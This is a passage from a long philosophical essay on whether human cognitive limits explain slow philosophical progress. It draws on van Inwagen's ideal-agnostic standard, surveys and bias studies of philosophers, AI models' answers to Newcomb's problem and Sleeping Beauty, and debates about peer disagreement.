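Van Inwagen defines a successful philosophical argument in terms of an imaginary debate, whose conditions Hu describes in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*. The debaters are as intelligent as possible, intellectually honest and extremely patient, and they have all the time they need. The audience consists of "ideal agnostics", who have the same virtues and no initial leaning toward either side. An argument for a claim succeeds if a debater could use it to make this audience believe the claim, despite the best objections of an ideal opponent. The debater doesn't have to convert the opponent. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, approve of this choice because a committed opponent is too hard to persuade.

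Van Inwagen believes that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion succeeds in this sense. According to Hanna's *Philosophical success* (2014), van Inwagen's evidence is that philosophers disagree so much. If one of their arguments could convince ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis now has.

Chalmers replies that human beings are too far from ideal for this to follow. Even a perfect proof won't convince people who can't follow it. Anyone who accepts the limits claim has a special reason to agree, because the worse people are at assessing arguments, the weaker their disagreement is as evidence of what ideal agnostics would think. Van Inwagen's pessimism about human ability therefore weakens his case for pessimism about the arguments. And even if every existing argument fails, a more capable species might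 find better ones.

Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object that the definition fails for the best arguments. Suppose an argument has generally known premises and a conclusion that obviously follows from them. Perfectly rational people would already believe the conclusion, so nobody could be an ideal agnostic about it. Hu answers that such people might know each premise but never have considered them together. Clever people often make progress by connecting things that everyone already knew.

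Van Inwagen draws his audience of ideal agnostics from our own time and culture, so they mostly start with the beliefs that are common among us. He accepts that an argument for infinite space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but not a modern one. Hanna adds that even an audience from a single culture might split, because making everyone competent and unbiased wouldn't obviously remove every difference in what they found plausible. He would count an argument as successful if it convinced enough of them. He doesn't identify any differences that would certainly remain, so a split is only a possibility. But if it could happen among ideal agnostics, it could happen in a more capable species too.

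Fischer and Tognazzini consider a weaker standard, under which an argument succeeds if it makes a neutral person somewhat more inclined to accept the conclusion. The evidence that moved the two reasoners to 0.95 and 0.18 would move someone who started at 0.5 to about 0.67. Many philosophical arguments may well succeed by this standard without producing agreement.

A more capable species could still be arguing about philosophy even if its members shared all their premises and made no mistakes. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough to settle every philosophical question. A proof can usually end a mathematical debate, while a philosopher can always hope to find another counterargument. Wei Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep correcting its answer forever. Even if the computer reaches the right answer and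 never changes it again, an observer can't be sure that it has finished.

### Knowledge that goes beyond consistency

The objection assumes that we can't use reasoning to establish which premises are true. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to doubt this, pointing out that people know many things that neither logic nor observation can establish. For instance, we know that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Yet the five-minute theory is consistent and fits everything anyone has ever observed. If we know that it is false, we must know this by some means other than checking for consistency.

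Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people have similar knowledge in philosophy, for example that average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average wellbeing, is false. Suppose a billion people live in torment, at a wellbeing level of −100. Creating another billion at −90 would raise the average to −95, so the theory counts this as an improvement. Nearly everyone finds that absurd, although the theory doesn't contradict itself.

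Bentham's Bulldog credits this knowledge to a general ability to reason, which evolved for other purposes, and infers that beings who reason better might discover more. Bentham's Bulldog also estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

The blogger's examples are less decisive than they seem. Perhaps everyone rejects the five-minute theory because humans share a starting point, and beings with a different one might never reject it. The blogger also counts it as knowledge that the answer to Sleeping Beauty is 1/3, which halfers deny. The rejection of average utilitarianism can be explained without supposing that people reach premises directly by reason. They may have used their intelligence to find a consequence of the theory, then rejected the theory because that consequence conflicted with an intuition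 they already had about creating lives of torment.

This more modest process can still change a starting point. The logician Gottlob Frege adopted a basic law that implied, roughly, that there is a set for every condition. Russell then considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't, which is a contradiction. So Russell refuted one of Frege's starting points by reasoning alone. Nobody has worked out the full consequences of utilitarianism or of Kant's ethics, so we don't know whether either contains a similar flaw or has a consequence that its supporters couldn't accept.

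Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this may not be enough. Careful reflection might make a person's beliefs consistent without correcting a mistaken starting point. Perhaps an ideal Kantian is neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, and increasingly competent thinkers would diverge. Bentham's Bulldog considers this far from obvious, because people already seem to know many things they could not have learned through skill at logic alone.

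### Which questions does the objection cover?

The objection is most convincing about basic principles in ethics. There may be no fact about which of these are correct, and no observation bears on them directly. But many moral disputes are not about basic principles. People who disagree about punishment, for example, may disagree about whether it deters crime, or may hold general views that conflict with their own judgments about particular cases. A more capable species could resolve much of this disagreement before it reached a difference that reasoning couldn't remove.

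Intelligence helps more with questions that clearly have a true answer. Whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, as Bentham's Bulldog notes, and neither does the right theory of time. People with different starting beliefs can continue to disagree about these questions, but strong enough evidence would overcome the difference. A single discovery that favored a view by 100 to 1 would raise the second reasoner's credence in it from 0.1 to about 0.92. A species better at inventing arguments and experiments would be more likely to make such a discovery, if there is one.

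Sleeping Beauty falls somewhere in between. If the question isn't just ambiguous, the two sides disagree about rules for rational belief, which no experiment can test. But they disagree less deeply than the Kantian and the utilitarian seem to. Halfers and thirders find most of the same principles plausible, but disagree about which one to give up when these conflict. That makes the dispute more like the one about average utilitarianism, since both sides could accept a newly discovered consequence as a reason against a view. Better reasoners would therefore have a fair chance of agreeing. But they might still weigh the consequences differently even after seeing all of them, and then greater intelligence would not help.

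## Has greater ability brought more philosophical agreement so far?

We know of no species more capable than ours, so the evidence has to come from smaller differences. Some philosophers are more able than others, some have spent years on a problem their colleagues barely know, and AI models have improved greatly within a few years. If better reasoning brings agreement, we might already see some sign of it.

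### The most able philosophers

Chalmers has the impression that the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as philosophers in general do. He thinks this holds on any reasonably neutral measure of ability, meaning one that doesn't give either side credit for being right. He didn't survey philosophers to check this, but few would find it surprising.

Even if he is right, a much larger difference in ability could still matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the average philosopher picks the right one 52% of the time, while the most able philosophers pick it 56% of the time. On the coin-toss measure of agreement, where unanimity scores 1, the two groups score about 0.002 and 0.014, so both look almost evenly divided. A species whose members were right 95% of the time would score 0.81.

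Disagreement among able philosophers is also consistent with extra ability never helping. It is evidence only against the idea that a little more ability brings a lot more agreement. Able people may also be less divided than they appear, because philosophers often earn a reputation for ability by defending something that most of their colleagues reject.

### Specialists and Newcomb's problem

You are offered a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is almost always right has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Do you take only the closed box, or both?

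In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favored two boxes and 31% one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favored two and 21% one.

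This table compares the same post's figures for other specialists with its figures for all philosophers at the departments that resemble those in the 2009 survey. The scores use the coin-toss measure and leave out anyone who chose neither answer.

| Question | All philosophers | Specialists | Score, all | Score, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: two boxes or one | 43% to 28% | Decision theorists, 73% to 23% | 0.04 | 0.27 |
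| Footbridge: don't push or push | 58% to 23% | Normative ethicists, 70% to 17% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Moral realism or anti-realism | 62% to 27% | Meta-ethicists, 68% to 22% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Physicalism or non-physicalism | 59% to 27% | Philosophers of mind, 60% to 26% | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Specialists agree with one another more on all four questions, though these departments had only 22 decision theorists. But philosophers of mind are almost exactly as divided as everyone else about physicalism, the biggest question about the mind.

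Students seem to start out without the specialists' preference for two boxes. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in 2009, 40 of 217 philosophy undergraduates favored one box, 35 favored two, and the rest chose neither. Among 931 faculty members, 198 favored one box and 292 favored two. The faculty had learned more, but they had also been through more selection. A student who finds the case for two boxes compelling may be more likely to take up decision theory, where most colleagues will agree.

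The specialists could also be converging on a mistake. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls them "astonishingly wrong", since people who take one box end up richer. Many decision theorists would reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Both sides know how much money each choice tends to bring, so this is another dispute about which principle to apply.

These comparisons are a limited guide to whether a more capable species would agree more, because a decision theorist isn't necessarily cleverer than a historian of philosophy. They compare people of roughly equal ability who have spent different amounts of time on a problem.

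### Does training make judgment steadier?

Philosophical training might at least protect people from influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving over 300 professional philosophers and over 2,000 other people the same moral cases in different orders.

One pair was the footbridge case and a version in which someone can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

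*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) tested whether the wording of a case affects philosophers' judgments. In the standard version of the case it adapted, a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600. People tend to prefer the certain program when they read that 200 will be saved, but not when they read that 400 will die, although the outcome is the same. Philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other academics. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and those who claimed expertise on these issues were no less susceptible.

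These experiments are good evidence that philosophical training doesn't make people's intuitions reliable, which supports the idea that premises get much of their appeal from something other than argument. But the order in which people see the cases can't explain why philosophers divide into lasting schools, since Kantians and utilitarians have presumably met these cases in every order. The experiments also compared people with different training rather than different intelligence, so they don't show whether much more intelligent beings would have steadier intuitions.

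Byrd's two studies, whose participants included philosophers, come closer to measuring ability. They used reflection tests, which contain questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Besides leaning toward atheism, people who did better on the tests were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in a trolley case. Most such links disappeared when Byrd controlled for skill with numbers, personality, age, philosophical training and other factors. Even then, less reflective people were more likely to believe in God, and more reflective people were more likely to think that science reveals what the world is really like.

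These results slightly support the idea that better reasoners would agree more, but only on a few questions. A link between reflection and an opinion doesn't show that the opinion is correct. The tests also cover only a narrow range of ability, because a philosopher who avoids every trap would get the same score as a far more capable being.

### What more capable AI models choose

AI language models, which learn from human writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, vary more in ability than philosophers do. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. As *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) recounts, they found that models with greater general capability, and those better at decision theory, were more likely to take one box.

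According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, the current version of the test has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about the model's own preferences. A question with a correct answer might ask what causal decision theory recommends in some situation. Random guessing would score 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 98%.

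The correlation between skill at these questions and preference against causal decision theory has persisted in newer models. Across models up to 2026, it is about 0.8 overall, 0.97 among Anthropic's models, and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

One possible explanation is that all the models lean equally toward evidential decision theory, and the more capable ones are better at working out what it recommends. The test's creators checked this using groups of questions about the same situation. Even after they accounted for how well a model understood what each theory recommended there, its general capability still helped predict its choices.

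This is the clearest case so far of a philosophical opinion that changes with ability. However, human specialists lean toward taking two boxes, while more capable models lean toward taking one. If Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, at least one of these trends leads away from it. The preferences of Anthropic's leading models also track their release dates as closely as their skill, so the cause could be something else that changed between models, such as their training text.

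### Agreement on the answer, but not on the reason

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in June 2025 that all the leading models chose one box. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the test in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and added Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and said that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. In the 2020 survey, humans who favored 1/3 outnumbered those who favored 1/2 by only about three to two.

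A small change to Newcomb's problem showed that the models agreed less than they seemed to. The closed box now held $1,001 instead of $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Someone who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes. Kimi's model also switched. Grok's model got the same figures as DeepSeek's but still took one box, and one of the seven models declined to answer.

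This was an informal test with a few prompts, and the answers weren't very stable. Claude sometimes accepted the double halfer's position, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of essays defending it.

A larger study from the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models to 64 Newcomb-like problems. On average, 84% of the answers supported evidential decision theory. But the models scored 94% on questions about evidential decision theory and only 49% on questions about causal decision theory. Some models may have rejected causal decision theory without being able to apply it.

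A model's opinion can also change without any new argument. *kimi likes causal decision theory more after rl in twin 1* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played a game against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

The researchers generated 16 answers at a time, graded each by how it would do against the others, and trained the model to produce more answers like those with above-average grades. Suppose a fraction *c* of the answers cooperate:

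- An answer that cooperates earns about *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × (−1) = 2*c* − 1.
- An answer that defects earns about *c* × 2 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = 2*c*.

Defecting therefore always earns one point more than cooperating, so training favors it, even though every copy would do better if they all cooperated. Causal decision theory recommends defecting. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer, when asked directly, that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 questions about preferences, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way.

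The researchers made the effect as easy to produce as they could, so ordinary training may have a much weaker one. Still, Kimi's position on an abstract question changed because of what its training rewarded. Teachers and careers influence philosophers in a similar way, but here the researchers know that the training caused the change.

### Seven models or one source?

Suppose seven people gave the same answer to a hard puzzle with two possible answers, and each was 60% likely to be right, independently of the others. Their agreement would multiply the odds in favor of that answer by (0.6/0.4)<sup>7</sup>, or about 17. If all seven had taken the answer from the same book, their agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

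AI models are more like the second group. They learn from much of the same text, including essays about Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. Companies then adjust them using people's ratings, and raters at different companies may like the same kinds of answer. Some developers also train their models on the output of others. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* lists several such explanations for the models' unanimous answers, along with the possibility that the models are right.

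Models also tend to underestimate how much philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they trained, and asked the models to predict the philosophers' answers to the 2020 survey. The real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the predicted ones. The models tended to predict similar views for specialists in the same field even when the real specialists disagreed. The models were imitating other people rather than giving their own opinions, but the result shows that they can produce a false consensus.

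For a better test, developers could remove every discussion of Sleeping Beauty from the training text, then explain the experiment to the trained model and see what it concluded. If the answers moved steadily toward 1/3 as models became more capable, that would be evidence for the limits claim. The models would still have learned human habits of thought from the rest of the text, so the evidence would be stronger if several of them reached 1/3 by different arguments.

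We can also learn little from the tests so far about minds far above ours, because the models weren't far above us in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog judged in 2026 that their philosophical answers were better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'. In mathematics, Claude models helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis the same year. This contrast fits the idea that being able to check answers matters a great deal. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers train models with plentiful and reliable feedback, and philosophy offers little of it.

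### AI as a tool for philosophers

Some philosophers hope that AI can help people make progress even if it never becomes a great philosopher. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare AI's potential effect on philosophy to that of writing. They think philosophers would be much worse off without books and articles, and that AI tools could bring a similarly large gain.

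They describe six kinds of tool. The simpler ones would find relevant literature, summarize it, or translate an argument into formal logic. Others would simulate a past philosopher, or map how thousands of claims support or contradict each other. The most ambitious would reason from a large set of premises and show which combinations are consistent. Someone who entered a few hundred claims about consciousness might learn that a popular argument uses a word in two senses, or that two positions nobody had connected can't both be true.

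Such tools would ease the memory limits that make it hard to compare whole systems of belief. Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers who had them would be more likely to reach true beliefs, or at least get closer to the truth, and they count either as progress.

The main weakness is that the same tools would help every side. If a halfer used them to find a flaw in the thirder's argument, the thirder could use them to repair it. Chalmers says that the new methods of the past century produced "more sophisticated versions of old disagreements", and AI tools could easily do the same. Knowing which positions are consistent isn't enough to decide which one to accept. So philosophy might progress a good deal in Clay and Ontiveros's sense while philosophers remained as divided as they are now.

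### Letting each generation judge the next

Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to create AI philosophers that are better than human ones. The method relies on the idea that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce. Many people can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did excellent work, though few could have done it themselves.

Human philosophers would first grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would train the AIs to do better. This should produce AIs somewhat better than most human philosophers. These AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that, and so on. At every stage, the graders would try to reward skill rather than agreement with their own views.

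Some evidence suggests that people can grade arguments without first settling the question. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, with 2,140 expert ratings. Experts who rated the same argument agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them. The researchers combined this test with one on decision theory and one on whether a model's beliefs are consistent (a consistent model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone). The best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 on the combined index, and the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

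Models are therefore getting better at the kind of judging the ladder requires. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with Cooper about what makes an argument good.

The ladder's main weakness is that it might produce ever more skillful Kantians and utilitarians who are no closer to the truth, as Bentham's Bulldog grants. Graders may also lose the ability to recognize work better than their own, and they might not notice. A slight preference for a certain style of argument could grow stronger with each generation.

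Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several series of AIs and trusting them where they agree. That would work better if the series started with graders who disagreed. For example, halfers could grade the first generation of one series and thirders the first generation of another. If both series ended up at 1/3, the original graders' preferences probably wouldn't explain the agreement, but a shared bias in the training text still could.

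### Trusting methods that work elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog considers another plan, arguably the most promising, from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and others on general principles, or they might differ in how much they valued simplicity. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the AIs whose methods had worked best the philosophical questions.

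This has a clear advantage over the ladder, because the AI's forecasts are first checked against what happens. An AI with poor methods would make bad forecasts however well it argued.

Methods can be equally good at checkable questions and still disagree about philosophy. Two AIs might both try to make their credences as accurate as possible, but differ in how they measure accuracy when someone might wake up more than once without remembering the earlier times. The first averages accuracy over the wakings, and the second adds it up. Ordinary forecasts don't involve this kind of amnesia, so both AIs would make the same forecasts and get the same scores. But the first would conclude that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, and the second that it should be 1/3.

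The test could even favor the wrong kind of mind, since Wei Dai's idealized program, which can never question its starting probabilities, might be superb at forecasting and hopeless at philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good methods may not be enough if the right answers also depend on the right starting intuitions, but hopes that training for accuracy would remove common errors, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. That seems plausible for intuitions about numbers, which an AI can compare with known facts. It is harder to see how the same training would correct an intuition about what makes an act wrong.

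### Should anyone expect AI to do better?

Bentham's Bulldog also makes a more general case for automating philosophy. Evolution produced some philosophical knowledge without selecting for it, but developers could aim for philosophical skill directly, so we might expect them to do better. Philosophy also requires few experiments, so AIs could work through it quickly, and a great many of them could look for better methods.

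One objection is that some questions may require experiences that AIs lack. For example, a mind that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that people could build conscious AIs if necessary. But the more of our intuitions AIs inherit, the less we can learn from their agreement.

A reader of the essay raised a different problem, predicting that a superintelligent AI will reject moral realism and that philosophers will refuse to believe it. People can check a long mathematical proof with a program they already trust, but if an AI said that there are no moral truths, philosophers would have to judge its premises themselves or take its word for them.

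## What should someone who accepts the claim believe?

The claim that human cognitive limits explain slow philosophical progress is itself a disputed philosophical opinion. If temperament and training determine such opinions, they may have determined this one too. Someone might accept it mainly because they are gloomy or had a pessimistic supervisor.

### Does the claim undermine itself?

The objection goes as follows:

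1. When philosophers disagree about a hard question, causes unrelated to the truth mostly fix their opinions.
2. Whether human limits explain slow progress is a hard question, and philosophers disagree about it.
3. So causes unrelated to the truth probably fix people's opinions about this question too.
4. So people who accept the limits claim have little reason to trust their own opinion.

The objection is that believing the claim seems to take away one's reason for believing it. This doesn't show that the claim is false. A man who has been awake for two days may be right that sleepless people reason badly, even if he reasoned badly in reaching that conclusion.

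One reply is that the claim rests on evidence about people, not on philosophical argument. Nobody has to solve the mind–body problem to count how many philosophers are physicalists, or to find that the order in which they read cases affects their moral judgements. This is a good defense of what the claim says about disagreement and its causes, but a weaker defense of the idea that the arguments exceed what people can assess. The surveys might look much the same if the questions had no answers, and choosing between those explanations takes philosophical judgement.

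Another reply is to hold the claim with moderate confidence. Suppose people who can assess the arguments for it should have a credence of 0.9, and people who can't should stay at 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.9 thinks it 90% likely that they can't assess such arguments, so their credence should fall to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. But at 0.54 they have less reason to doubt their ability, so their credence should rise again. It settles at about 0.64, where *c* = 0.5*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*). With these invented numbers, the claim weakens the case for itself, but a credence above 0.5 is still justified.

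Chalmers would probably consider even 0.64 too high. He points out that whether humans can solve the big questions of philosophy is itself one of those questions, and he thinks we currently have no strong reason to favor either answer. The limits claim is a little safer than the view that humans can't solve them, because someone could expect humans to succeed eventually and still blame human limits for the delay.

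Optimists don't face this objection, because if people can assess philosophical arguments well, they can presumably assess the arguments for optimism. But this isn't evidence that optimism is true, since people who assess philosophical arguments badly could also mistakenly conclude that they assess them well.

### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

The limits claim also affects what its supporters should think about other philosophical questions. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the lecture about Oxford and Harvard, Cohen imagines identical twins separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet 20 years later, each has heard the other's arguments and learned to answer them. But each realizes that if she had been raised in her sister's place, she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs.

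Cohen turned this into a general argument. People have good reason to prefer their own belief to a rival one only if they can justifiably think their grounds are better. Many people can see that upbringing, rather than better grounds, explains why they hold their belief and someone else holds a rival one. It seems to follow that their beliefs are irrational. This doesn't apply to people who were brought up to think the earth is round, because they have overwhelming evidence. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, since we don't usually think ordinary religious and political beliefs are irrational.

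The philosopher Roger White takes up the same worry in *You just believe that because* (2010). According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White thinks that learning the cause of a belief is troubling only because it draws attention to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that able people at Harvard rejected, or would have rejected, the distinction he accepted.

Vavova replies that the worry can arise where nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, people who found out should still doubt it. This seems right, because they would learn that they had formed the belief in an unreliable way, and disagreement is only one sign of that.

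Vavova describes an imaginary experiment to explain when such a discovery matters. You watch a short video, then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and the data convince you that they do. Later the experimenters tell you that for half the participants, the video contained hidden messages that made them read the data this way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pets do help and that you must therefore have seen the video without the messages, because that reply assumes the belief in doubt.

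Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. Under a stricter principle, people would have to revise any belief unless they had independent reason to think they were reliable. Vavova rejects the stricter principle because nobody could have such a reason for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to general skepticism.

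Someone who accepts that cognitive limits explain slow philosophical progress has an independent reason to doubt their answers to all the hard questions of philosophy. This makes the claim more threatening than an ordinary explanation of someone's philosophical views by their upbringing. But the claim doesn't lead to general skepticism, because its supporters can still rely on everyday and scientific beliefs when they judge how reliable they are as philosophers.

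### A thirder who had a different teacher

Suppose a student became a thirder in a seminar taught by a thirder. She then learns that a halfer taught the same material to another class, and that most of the students in that class became halfers. If the two teachers were equally good, she has a reason to doubt her answer. She can't dismiss that reason by saying that 1/3 is correct and she was lucky to have the right teacher.

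Details about the teachers could also reassure the thirder. Vavova imagines that Quine was charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, a leading philosopher at Oxford, was a bore. Cohen could then suspect that personality had influenced students more at Harvard than at Oxford. Similarly, the thirder has less to worry about if her own teacher was dull and the halfer was famously charismatic. If she only imagines that a brilliant halfer might have converted her, she has learned nothing new about how she formed her belief.

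How far she should lower her confidence depends on how much the arguments affected her verdict. If 80% of her teacher's students would become thirders whichever answer was correct, her own verdict is no evidence about the puzzle. Suppose instead that 85% would become thirders if 1/3 were correct and 75% would if 1/2 were. Her verdict would then multiply the odds in favor of 1/3 by 85/75, or about 1.13, which would raise a credence of 50% to only about 53%.

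A permissivist might tell her not to worry, because the same evidence can make it rational to be either a thirder or a halfer. Vavova answers that she might still have violated her own standards. For example, she may value consistency but have overlooked a conflict in her views because she liked her teacher.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about such an influence worries someone but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that learning this can still give them a practical reason to address the worry. The thirder could ask one of the halfer's students to explain the argument that persuaded them. This would be worth doing, but it might not help much if her own teacher had already affected which arguments seemed strong to her.

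### Van Inwagen and David Lewis

Disagreement can be disturbing even without the point about teachers. Van Inwagen believes free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis rejected this, though he understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. In a 1994 essay, van Inwagen called Lewis "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability" and asked how he himself could go on believing what Lewis denied.

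*You Can't Trust a Philosopher*, by Richard Fumerton, describes when people can safely ignore disagreement. If two equally careful people add up the same column and get 5,432 and 5,433, neither should be confident. In the Monty Hall puzzle, by contrast, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning. Most people vehemently deny this when they first hear it, but their disagreement doesn't trouble Fumerton, because he once made the same mistake and understands how he corrected it.

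Van Inwagen can't treat Lewis as someone who has just heard the puzzle. He could say that philosophers are unreliable, so Lewis's opinion counts for little. Fumerton thinks philosophers nearly always have a strong reason to say this about their opponents, but that the same reason counts against their own opinions. In the 2009 survey, for example, no theory of what makes acts right had the support of much more than a quarter of respondents, so if only one is correct, most respondents didn't choose it.

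So it makes little difference whether van Inwagen thinks he and Lewis are both good judges or both bad ones. Their opposite verdicts cancel out if each is right 70% of the time, and neither verdict is evidence if each does no better than chance. To keep his confidence, van Inwagen needs a reason to think he judged this question better than Lewis did.

### Once an agnostic, always an agnostic?

Van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it could convert ideal agnostics, but his own standard seems to count against holding philosophical views at all. Alexander points out in *Three Consequences of van Inwagen's Account of Philosophical Success* that most of us were agnostic about most philosophical questions before we heard the arguments. If perfectly rational agnostics would remain agnostic after hearing the best case on each side, and we should try to be as rational as possible, then we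 should have remained agnostic too.

Alexander finds this conclusion hard to accept and treats it as a reason to doubt van Inwagen's account. A supporter of the limits claim might instead accept it because, even if the best arguments would convert all ideal agnostics to the same view of free will, that doesn't help people who can't tell which view it would be.

Alexander also asks why the ideal debaters have opinions. In one of van Inwagen's examples, Norma denies that there are abstract objects such as numbers, and Ronald accepts them. If Norma had a decisive argument, it would convert both the audience and Ronald. Alexander concludes that without one, she must hold her view for some reason that is not an argument. Perhaps van Inwagen has an insight about free will that he can't put into words. But Lewis could have claimed one too, and an onlooker would have no way to choose between their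 insights.

### Should people meet their opponents halfway?

Conciliationism is the view that people should give weight to the opinions of equally able opponents. It faces much the same objection as the limits claim. Gausselin explains in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* that because philosophers disagree about conciliationism, the view seems to require its supporters to reject it.

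Adam Elga, who started the philosophical debate about Sleeping Beauty, proposes an exception for disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that neither of the two main defenses of such an exception succeeds. Littlejohn (2019) argues in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* that the objection fails and that conciliationists might be right to be dogmatic about their own view.

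People who can't settle this dispute can still compromise. Suppose a thirder is 90% sure of her answer, and thinks it equally likely that she should drop to 50% because halfers disagree with her and that she may stay at 90%. A natural compromise is 70%. She would still be a thirder, but less confident.

She could also keep defending 1/3 without much confidence in it, as a lawyer can defend a client without being sure the client is innocent. If everyone stopped working on a view as soon as most of their colleagues rejected it, nobody would find out whether its problems could be fixed. This is a good reason to develop an unpopular view, but not to believe it.

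Some beliefs should barely change in response to disagreement. If a trusted colleague told Fumerton that 2 + 2 is not 4, he would suspect a joke, then a misunderstanding, then madness, but he would never seriously consider that the colleague might be right. The claim about cognitive limits concerns hard questions, so people who accept it can hold their beliefs about easy ones just as firmly.

### Do philosophers underrate the difficulty?

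If philosophy is as hard as the limits claim implies, philosophers ought to be modest about their answers. Wei Dai suspects that they aren't, and has listed these signs that they underestimate the difficulty of their subject:

- They show little interest in metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself.
- They show little interest in whether future AIs will be good at philosophy.
- They seldom worry that hard philosophical problems could hold up efforts to make AI safe.
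- They are very confident in their new solutions to old problems, even when they fail to convince many people.
- They rarely attack their own ideas in a sustained way or change their minds because of other people's arguments.
- They rarely argue that uncertainty is the right attitude, except sometimes in ethics.

Wei Dai suggests several causes, including ordinary overconfidence and an academic culture that doesn't reward people for admitting confusion. Those who think philosophy is extremely hard may also choose other careers.

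Two academic philosophers disputed parts of this. One said that most philosophers take the difficulty quite seriously, that metaphilosophy is flourishing, and that papers sound confident partly by convention. The other said that philosophers often become more interested in methods as they notice where their field is getting stuck, and gave examples of people who had publicly changed their minds. Hilary Putnam was famous for doing so, and Wesley Salmon gave up his own influential theory of causal explanation because of counterexamples. But the first philosopher conceded that few of their friends in the field had abandoned a project because they decided it was the wrong approach.

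The surveys give each side some support. Many philosophers were undecided about Sleeping Beauty, but few declined to take a side on physicalism. Philosophers may be less confident about physicalism than this suggests, because the pollsters counted people who only leaned toward an answer as having taken a side.

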